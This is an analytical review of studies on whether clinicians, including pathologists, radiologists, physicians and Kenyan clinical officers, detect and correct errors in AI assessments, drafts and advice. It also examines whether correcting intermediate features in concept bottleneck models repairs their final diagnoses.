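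More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance, on a measure similar to the weight of advice, fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Someone who relies less on the AI follows less of its good advice as well as its bad advice, so this result does not establish that experienced pathologists corrected more errors.

### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

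If a sample's true value is 15%, the pathologist estimates 35% and the AI estimates 30%, the apparent agreement may make the pathologist more confident. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation. A clear disagreement would at least give the pathologist a reason to look again.

The researchers selected cases in which a participant was wrong by more than five points both alone and with AI. In 78 of these, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate and wrong in the same direction; in another 139, it was more than 15 points away. Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it resembled their own error and 0.43 when it did not. They were also more confident when the estimates were similar, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

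This is weak evidence that experts give extra weight to an AI that shares their mistake. The two weights have standard errors of 0.17 and 0.06, so the difference between them is only about as large as its own standard error and could easily be due to chance. It is also hard to tell which estimate the final answer followed when the two are nearly the same. The confidence gap is between different sets of cases, and participants may have felt surer about some images from the start. The analysis leaves out participants who recovered from a shared error, so it cannot show how often such errors go uncorrected.

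Shared errors may still be common. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment on ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed. These cases made up two-thirds of the experiment's errors.

### What time pressure changed

Overturned judgements were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. In these cases, the final estimates missed the truth by more on average with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points). This difference could be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely within both.

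There is better evidence that participants relied on the AI more when they were short of time. Across all estimates, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. On average, this was reasonable, because time pressure increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when participants worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had AI.

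*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, but people may simply have relied on the AI more. The analysis measured how much of the gap between a person's first estimate and the AI's remained in their final answer. Someone who always moves 40% of the way towards the AI leaves 60% of the gap, however far apart the two estimates were. Under time pressure, the remaining share fell from 65% to 56%, which is also what greater reliance on the AI would produce.

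The countdown was also artificial. The screen blurred after seven and a half seconds, although participants could still enter an answer. In a laboratory, time pressure comes from the number of samples waiting, and a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult one.

### Why agreement can mislead

Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, found a clearer benefit. At a Swiss seminar, 69 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in ten images of bowel cancer. They then saw the same images with the software's percentage and an overlay marking each cell as tumour or non-tumour. The typical spread of their estimates around the true value fell from 9.9 points to 5.8. Agreement, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.80 to 0.93, and the pathologists became more confident.

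The improvement is about as large as the anchoring model predicts. If the software were exactly right, pathologists who moved about 41% of the way to its estimate would reduce a spread of 9.9 points to 5.8. Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing the images a second time.

Frei and colleagues found that the improvement persisted when the software was slightly wrong, but we can't infer from this how a large error would affect pathologists' estimates. When everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards one number, their estimates converge whether or not that number is right. The following table shows three pathologists who each move 44% of the way to the AI's estimate for a sample with 20% tumour cells.

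| | First estimate | After an AI estimate of 20% | After an AI estimate of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist A | 10% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Pathologist B | 20% | 20.0% | 31.0% |
| Pathologist C | 30% | 25.6% | 36.6% |

The range shrinks from 20 points to about 11 in both cases. But with the wrong AI estimate, all three pathologists end up above the 25% threshold, though two of them started below it. A laboratory that measured quality by agreement between pathologists would record the same improvement either way. A second opinion would also be less useful if the second pathologist had seen the same AI estimate.

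### Mistakes in individual cells

An overlay shows which cells the software has counted, so in principle a pathologist can find its mistakes one cell at a time. Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* by asking experts to review computer-generated cell labels that contained planted errors. Some of the labels marked mitotic figures, the dividing cells that pathologists count to judge how aggressive a cancer is. The computer's labels raised accuracy on mitotic figures by 27%, but the experts tended to overlook the planted errors.

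The researchers had added as many false mitotic figures as they had removed real ones, so the errors cancelled out in the total count. An expert who checked only whether the total looked plausible would have had no reason to suspect them.

AI may be more reliable at helping pathologists find cells they would have missed than at helping them avoid false positives. In *Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses*, 24 readers counted mitotic figures with and without AI. With AI, 21 readers identified more mitotic figures, but only 13 flagged fewer cells by mistake.

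False marks don't always make the final score wrong, though. The software in *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* had low precision, meaning that many of the cells it marked were not dividing. Two pathologists still gave the right mitosis score more often when they used it. One improved from 62% to 76% and the other from 64% to 78%. They presumably rejected many of the false marks, or accepted too few to change the score.

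### Wrong diagnoses from tissue

Pathologists also use AI to classify whole tumours, and an early experiment on liver cancer showed how much their accuracy depends on whether the AI is right. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to distinguish the two most common types of primary liver cancer on 80 slides. The distinction matters because a liver transplant is an accepted treatment for one type but often unsuitable for the other. The pathologists selected part of each slide to upload, and the assistant returned a probability for each type with a heatmap.

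Average accuracy hardly changed, at 89.8% without the assistant and 91.4% with it, but the assistant had large effects in both directions. It multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when it was right and cut them to about a quarter when it was wrong. A pathologist with an 80% chance of being right alone would have about a 94% chance with correct advice and a 50% chance with wrong advice.

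Wrong advice seemed to reduce accuracy most on tumours that were hard to classify. Pathologists diagnosed 76% of these correctly without the assistant but only 31% when its advice was wrong. On easier tumours, the figures were 92% and 65%. However, the unaided percentages cover all slides of each kind, and the slides that the assistant got wrong may have been harder for people too.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, found that pathologists corrected AI better in an experiment on biopsies of the larynx. Eight pathologists read 115 slides, 39 of them with invasive cancer, both with and without AI. The program missed six of the cancers, which gave the pathologists 48 chances to correct it. They caught the cancer in 29 of these readings (60%) and missed it in 19. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had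 recognised the cancer when working alone. The program had given all six slides low confidence scores, but the less experienced pathologists followed its predictions anyway. The pathologists rejected all three of the program's false cancer diagnoses. Overall, AI reduced the number of missed cancers from about 54 to 35 in 312 readings of cancer slides.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with a lower correction rate. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-aided readings. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of these, or 22%, and gave the AI's wrong answer in 93.

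In 81 of those 93 errors, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without AI but was wrong with it. These 12 make up 0.2% of all AI-aided readings and 10% of the 120 readings with wrong advice. The pathologists could have been right alone in at most 39 of those 120 readings, so wrong advice overturned at least 31% of their right judgements (12 of 39).

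Pathologists in the trial also made errors by ignoring correct AI advice. AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%, but the AI's predictions were right 97.7% of the time. The pathologists still made roughly 430 errors when using AI, about 340 of them in cases where the AI had given the right answer.

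## Do clinicians catch errors in AI-written drafts and advice?

Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, now draft replies to patients, write radiology reports and suggest diagnoses from a clinician's notes. A radiologist can judge a mark on a scan by examining one spot, but a draft may contain a dozen statements, each of which the clinician has to check against the scan, the patient's record or current medical guidance. Wrong statements read as smoothly as right ones. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

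An omission in a draft, like a cancer that a program leaves unmarked, gives the clinician nothing to check. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The advice about diet may have been accurate, so a physician who only checked the draft's sentences could have approved it without thinking of pregnancy. To notice the missing question, the physician had to think through the patient's message from the beginning, which is much of the work hospitals hope drafts will save.

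The edit rate is also less informative for text, because a physician who rewrites the greeting counts as having edited the draft even if they leave a wrong dose in it.

### Replies to patients' messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians check such replies by planting errors in them. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained serious errors:

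- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the wrong AI-written drafts on average. For each of the four wrong drafts, at least 13 physicians missed the error. Seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited it and left the error in place. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

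Only five of the 20 primary care physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis. The draft gave generic information about stomach viruses, which a physician could find unobjectionable. All of the physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment has no comparison group that wrote without them. But the child had textbook signs of the condition, and it seems unlikely that 15 of the 20 would have overlooked them when writing their own reply.

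The physicians did not seem to realise how much they had missed. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, more accurate drafts could lead to fewer errors overall but make physicians less likely to catch those that remain.

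Clinicians seem more selective in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. Some of this editing has little to do with safety, because the drafts tend to be long and need shortening. The Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians and found that AI replies often included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, says that changing 75% of a message may take a physician longer than writing a new one. A busy physician therefore has a reason to either discard a long draft or skim it.

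Clinicians can find most errors in a text when that is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment with 200 radiology reports into which researchers had introduced omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with Biro's, because the radiologists were looking for mistakes, while a physician answering a patient is mainly trying to finish the reply. The radiologists could also find some of the errors, such as misspellings, from the text alone.

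### Draft radiology reports

Radiologists often begin a report with a template that describes a normal scan, then change the lines that don't apply. An AI draft already describes the patient's supposed abnormalities. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in a pilot with one qualified radiologist and two trainees. Each reported on 20 chest CT scans, half with a template and half with a draft. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the scans' original reports, and planted one to three errors in half of the drafts.

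The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with drafts. An independent radiologist counted about eight clinically significant errors in the 30 final reports that began as drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates (averages of 0.27 and 0.38 per report). This difference could easily be due to chance.

These figures give only a rough idea of the correction rate. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, so the readers faced between 15 and 45 errors. If all eight remaining errors were planted, the readers would have corrected at least seven of 15, or 37 of 45. The rate could be lower, however, because they may also have left planted errors that the independent radiologist considered too minor to count.

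The drafts were also unusually helpful. GPT-4 based them on the original reports, so a draft without planted errors gave the reader another radiologist's findings. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which drew attention to the false ones. It didn't help readers spot omissions, because a line that wrongly described an organ as normal looked like any other line of the template. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it. A pilot with three readers is too small to show whether radiologists reliably correct drafts.

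Real AI drafts may contain errors about as often as radiologists' own reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists rated AI-generated and original reports for the same chest X-rays. In 12.3% of the AI reports and 11.0% of the originals, they found errors that they could fix by changing an existing sentence. They found more than one omission in 1.3% of the AI reports and 0.8% of the originals.

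This similarity makes it harder to interpret studies of drafts in clinical use. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 X-rays that radiologists at an American hospital system reported with AI drafts. The radiologists averaged 160 seconds per report, compared with 189 seconds for similar X-rays without a draft. Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports and found no difference in accuracy between those written with and without drafts.

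Accuracy did not fall, which is reassuring, but this does not show that the radiologists corrected the drafts. If a program's drafts are about as accurate as radiologists' own reports, radiologists could sign them unread without lowering average accuracy. The reports would contain different errors, though, and patients would no longer benefit from having both the program and a radiologist read their images.

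AI drafts may improve the work of less experienced radiologists. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts averaged 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist then revised every report before the hospital issued it, so two people had a chance to catch a draft's errors before the report entered the patient's record.

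### Diagnostic advice with errors in it

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

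Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations were flawed, so if the scores cover all six cases equally, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points.

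Both groups had access to AI, so like the BI-RADS experiment, the trial does not show how many correct judgements the AI's errors changed. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm from these errors without preventing it entirely.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 trained physicians again received flawed recommendations in three of six cases. Those who also saw the AI's benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

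*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline by recording physicians' answers before and after advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, an AI system that cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice and could then change their own answer.

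Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to work out the effect of right and wrong advice separately:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The correction rate was therefore 34%, although the physicians had answered 52% of these questions correctly on their own. After seeing the wrong advice, they changed 17 of their 48 right answers to wrong ones. In the other 44 decisions, the physician was also wrong at first and never reached the right answer. Overall, the physicians would have done slightly better by copying CORA, which was right in 87.5% of the decisions.

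Citations can make a wrong AI answer more convincing, even though they should make it easier to check. When CORA was wrong and physicians had initially been right, they kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer. They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without showing that it is correct.

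The citations may not have caused these physicians to change their minds. They rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then judged its sources generously. The researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, and the comparison involves only 48 decisions.

Seeing an AI's reasoning may not help physicians detect its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from the AI. Showing them the AI's reasoning did not reduce this effect, although the estimates were very imprecise.

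### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has provided evidence from real consultations. Its clinicians are mainly clinical officers, who are not physicians but diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. In 2024, they could click a button in the electronic record to send a patient's anonymised notes to GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 1,469 of these consultations, comparing the clinician's initial notes, the AI's advice and the final record.

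Some of the AI's mistakes were obvious, such as interpreting "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The harmful recommendations were usually more believable. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, including 54 with an inappropriate medication and 37 in which the AI left out an important possible diagnosis.

Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 consultations and partly in 42, so 67 final records contained at least some of it. They did not act on it in the other 48 (42%). In 118 consultations, the AI helped remove a risk from the clinician's own notes, fully in 67 and partly in 51. Follow-up reviews found that the harmful advice had not harmed any patients.

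Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The gap may simply reflect how rarely clinicians changed their notes, rather than a preference for bad advice. In 62% of consultations, they made no changes in response to the AI. When the researchers re-examined the recommendations that the panel had classed as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down.

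Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and never reads the AI's comments. The final record would suggest that the clinician adopted harmful advice if the AI approved of the antibiotic, or ignored beneficial advice if it objected. A habit of leaving notes unchanged could therefore raise the measured rate of adopting harmful advice and lower the rate for beneficial advice. The clinician would still have missed a chance to catch an error, but the AI would not have caused that failure.

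The records have other limits as evidence that the advice led clinicians to change their notes. A clinician may have changed the notes after seeing the advice to reflect something they had already thought of but not yet typed. There was no comparison group without the tool, and clinicians may have consulted it more often for difficult patients. The panel's judgements of harm were also partly subjective, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. The 67 records show how often harmful advice matched what the clinician finally wrote, but the advice may have changed the clinician's mind less often than that.

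### Trials of a later version

Clinicians often ignored good advice from the 2024 tool, so Penda introduced a redesigned version in January 2025. It checks the notes automatically at several points in a consultation and displays a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. Clinicians might respond quite differently to these alerts than to advice they had requested, so the correction rate from the audit may not apply to the new version.

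*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the new version of the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who had it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

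At first, clinicians did not act on many of the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an alert still red. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians with the tool than among those without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. The share fell substantially after Penda coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues.

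Like an agreement rate, this measure does not account for whether the AI was right, so the coaching may have led clinicians to accept more of its errors along with more of its good advice.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the new version with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish that patients benefited.

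The tool improved the clinicians' recorded decisions. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. An independent review attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the AI.

Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to alerts judged safe and appropriate. Clinicians therefore seem to have lost far more by failing to act on good advice than by accepting bad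 advice.

As in breast screening, good advice from the tool can outweigh the errors that clinicians fail to catch. About 77% of the 1,000 alerts influenced the clinician's decision at least partly. If clinicians had followed good and bad alerts equally often, they would have acted on about 705 good ones and 32 bad ones. Whether the alerts do more good than harm depends on how serious the 32 errors are and how many of the 705 improvements matter to the patient. Newer models would probably give fewer bad alerts than GPT-4o, which Penda used in all of these studies, but clinicians would not necessarily catch a larger share of the bad ones.

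## Does correcting an intermediate finding repair the final answer?

When a radiologist dismisses a false mark or a physician rewrites a draft, the clinician gives the final answer, so catching the error also repairs the answer. When software calculates the answer from the corrected finding, the correction is less certain to repair it, because the finding may have little influence on the calculation or a second error may remain.

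### How a correction spreads

Concept bottleneck models are the simplest case, because they calculate their answer in two separate steps. In the notation of Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, the steps are:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion. The first step, g, estimates whether each of several named features (the concepts) is present and outputs a list ĉ of numbers between 0 and 1. The second step, f, calculates the answer ŷ from that list. If a person overwrites one of the numbers, the software runs f again on the new list. It does not process the image again or update the numbers for the other features.

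Suppose that f uses three features of a skin lesion: an atypical pigment network (an uneven mesh of brown lines), a blue-white veil and irregular streaks. It adds them up with fixed weights:

score = −1.5 + 2 × network + 2 × veil + 0.5 × streaks

The model predicts "melanoma" when the score is above 0, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability. The lesion in this example is a melanoma that has a veil but no atypical network or streaks. The model gets all three features wrong, with estimates of 0.9 for the network, 0.2 for the veil and 0.6 for the streaks.

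| Dermatologist's correction | Score | Probability of melanoma | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73% | Melanoma (right) |
| Streaks from 0.6 to 0 | 0.7 | 67% | Melanoma (right) |
| Network from 0.9 to 0 | −0.8 | 31% | Not melanoma (wrong) |
| Network to 0 and veil from 0.2 to 1 | 0.8 | 69% | Melanoma (right) |
| All three features | 0.5 | 62% | Melanoma (right) |

Each correction moves the score by the size of the change multiplied by the feature's weight. Correcting the streaks moves it by only 0.3, which is too little to change the answer. Correcting the network moves it by 1.8 and turns a right answer into a wrong one, although the dermatologist is right about the network. The model's errors on the network and the veil had been cancelling out, and the dermatologist corrected only the one on the network.

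People will often correct only some of the errors. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that a model may have hundreds of concepts, too many to expect users to verify them all. True corrections can also do harm with real medical images. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe a model that got several features wrong in an ultrasound image of a benign breast lesion. Correcting the lesion's shape or margin improved the model's prediction, but correcting its calcifications made the prediction worse.

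Features also differ greatly in how much they affect the final answer. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, built a model that uses both the image and a radiologist's description of the lesion. For one cancer, deleting "indistinct" from the description of the margin cut the predicted probability of malignancy by 74 percentage points. For one benign lesion, deleting "hypoechoic" (darker than the surrounding tissue) raised the probability by 33 points and made the answer wrong. A clinician who doesn't know which features have this much influence can't tell which ones most need checking.

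Developers can train a model so that true corrections do less harm, but it may then respond less to every correction. Lai and colleagues tested one such method on bird photographs, holding the model's starting predictions fixed. The method removed about 91% of the harm from correcting a single feature, but also about 91% of the benefit. When they used a different method on breast ultrasound, harm fell in all 21 comparisons, but the lost benefit always exceeded the avoided harm. Their ultrasound models recognised the features poorly, so the balance might differ in a better model.

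Some models also use information outside the named features. Lai and colleagues tested one on birds that passes 50 named features to f, along with 32 unnamed numbers from the image. The extra numbers can make the model more accurate, but a person cannot correct them.

### Corrections by a program that has the answer key

Much of the evidence that corrections help comes from simulations in which a program replaces the model's wrong features with the correct ones. Since the program never overlooks an error or changes a correct value, the results show roughly what a perfect checker could achieve.

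Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran such a simulation in *NeRD*, using 395 images of skin lesions that the models had to classify as melanoma or not. They compared a concept bottleneck model with their own system, NeRD, which lists a few features before giving a diagnosis. Correcting the features raised the concept bottleneck model's accuracy by 4.05 points, to 83.04%, and NeRD's by 5.06 points, to 85.82%. NeRD needed an average of 2.26 corrections per image, compared with 6.56 for the concept bottleneck model.

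The program corrected only images for which the model had both the diagnosis and at least one feature wrong. The gains in accuracy therefore amount to 16 repaired diagnoses out of 82 for the concept bottleneck model and 20 out of 73 for NeRD. The concept bottleneck model still misdiagnosed the other 66 images with every feature correct. Those errors must come from the second step, either because f weights the features badly or because the features are not enough to determine the diagnosis.

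Even a perfect checker would have repaired only about a fifth of these misdiagnoses. If a dermatologist fully corrected the features in a random half of the 82 images, that would repair eight diagnoses on average.

The choice of images also meant that any change of answer was an improvement, because every selected diagnosis was wrong and there were only two possible answers. A dermatologist doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are wrong, and would also edit features in images that the model had diagnosed correctly, which could make those diagnoses wrong.

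In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the program edited those images too. For every image in two large test sets, it raised the values of all the features that were truly present. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, this repaired 41% of the model's wrong answers and made 2.7% of its right answers wrong. On bird photographs, it repaired 61% and made 9.9% wrong. Because the model had been right about most of the birds, the edits created roughly one new error for every two they repaired.

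The gain also depends on the task. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) corrected every wrong feature in models that predict whether a growth is malignant. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant growth higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| Type of growth | AUC with the model's features | AUC with corrected features | Gain |
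|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

The large gain for lung nodules may be partly due to how the researchers defined the right answer. They took both the correct features and the correct diagnosis from radiologists' ratings of each nodule's appearance and likelihood of malignancy. Replacing the model's features with the radiologists' descriptions would therefore bring its answer closer to the radiologists' opinion, but might not bring it as close to the result of a biopsy.

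### Corrections by people

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used people instead of the program. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images, each showing either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look like melanoma. A concept bottleneck model suggested whether the growth was malignant and displayed its estimates for 22 features. Participants could change each estimate with a slider, and the suggestion updated immediately. The model was right on seven of the ten images.

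Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 edits in total. Only 14 of these (15%) changed the model's answer. The edited features mostly became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not. Each participant diagnosed ten images, and those who edited were right about as often (55 of 70, or 78.6%) as those who didn't (39 of 50, or 78.0%).

Furby and colleagues counted 48 of the edits as likely corrections, because the participant moved a slider once and set it close to "present" or "absent". They classed the other 45 as adjustments rather than attempts to fix an error. Participants made these when they were unsure about a feature or wanted to see how the model's output would change, and some later moved a slider back to about where it had started. The share of true corrections that changed the answer could therefore be higher than 15%.

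Still, the edits did not increase participants' agreement with the model. Participants edited features in about 32 of the 120 readings. They agreed with the model's original answer in 21 of those, and with its answer after the last edit in 21 as well. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model gave little weight to the features that participants considered important. If so, a dermatologist could correct features that would change a colleague's mind without changing the model's answer.

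The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Two participants made nearly 60 of the 93 edits. Participants also chose whether to edit, so those who did may have differed in skill or confidence from those who didn't. A fairer test would randomly assign people to a version with or without working sliders.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Corrections improved the advice only when the researchers used a model that misread some of the cards. This makes sense because the right move in blackjack follows from the cards, so once a player has corrected a misread card, f has all the information required to find that move. The features of a skin lesion determine the diagnosis less completely.

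Bogani and colleagues ran two randomized experiments with 705 members of the public. In the first, participants judged whether emails were genuine or fraudulent. The model used six features, such as whether the email put the reader under time pressure, and classified eight of every ten emails correctly. Participants were right 76% of the time without help and 81% when they saw only the model's answer. Those who could also see the features reached 83%, as did those who could see and edit them.

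When the model got an email wrong, participants answered correctly 68% of the time if they could see the features but not edit them, and 55% of the time if they saw only the model's answer. Seeing the features seems to have helped people reject a wrong answer, but being able to recalculate the model's answer did not improve their overall accuracy. A feature such as time pressure is partly a matter of opinion, which makes it hard to correct with confidence.

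In the second experiment, participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart by visible features, such as a striped chest. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both experiments that these models help when the task seems difficult, the features are easy to identify and people actively use the controls. The evidence for the last condition is weaker, because people who choose to use the controls may be more careful anyway.

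### Facts extracted from patient records

Color Health's Cancer Copilot lists the scans and laboratory tests that a patient with newly diagnosed cancer still needs before starting treatment. It works in two steps like a concept bottleneck model, but its second step uses explicit medical rules. First, a language model reads the patient's records and answers questions such as whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. It answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" and cites the sentences it relied on. After a clinician reviews these answers, the program applies rules from treatment guidelines to produce the list, which the clinician also reviews.

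Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Is What We Want*, tested the program on the records of 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer. They ran it twice for each patient, once with the records up to diagnosis and once with those up to the start of treatment. One primary care physician employed by Color reviewed all the output and changed 260 of the 12,532 extracted facts (2.1%).

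Al-Dajani and colleagues later sorted the changes. The changes corrected a real mistake by the program in 1.3% of all facts, or about 160. Most of the rest dealt with quirks of the study data, such as placeholders for removed identifying details. The physician introduced an error in about 0.1% of the facts.

In the 100 runs for breast cancer, the program extracted 8,932 facts, or about 89 per run, and the physician took a median of 5.2 minutes per run to approve them, or about 3.5 seconds per fact. For colon cancer, the physician approved 36 facts in 2.3 minutes, or about 3.8 seconds each. That is enough time to read a question and its answer, but hardly enough to open the cited passage and judge whether it supports the answer, let alone search the record for missing facts. The physician presumably skimmed most of the list and looked closely only at answers that seemed odd.

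Al-Dajani and colleagues treat the facts that the physician left alone as correct, and on that basis describe the program as more than 95% accurate. But nobody else extracted the facts independently, so the number of errors that the physician missed is unknown. Given the 160 real corrections, it depends on the physician's correction rate:

| Assumed correction rate | Errors by the program | Errors missed | Missed errors per run |
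|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 178 | 18 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 320 | 160 | 0.8 |
| 33% | 480 | 320 | 1.6 |

The last row uses the rate at which physicians caught planted errors in AI-written replies to patients. If that rate applied here, the average run would still contain one or two wrong facts after the physician approved it.

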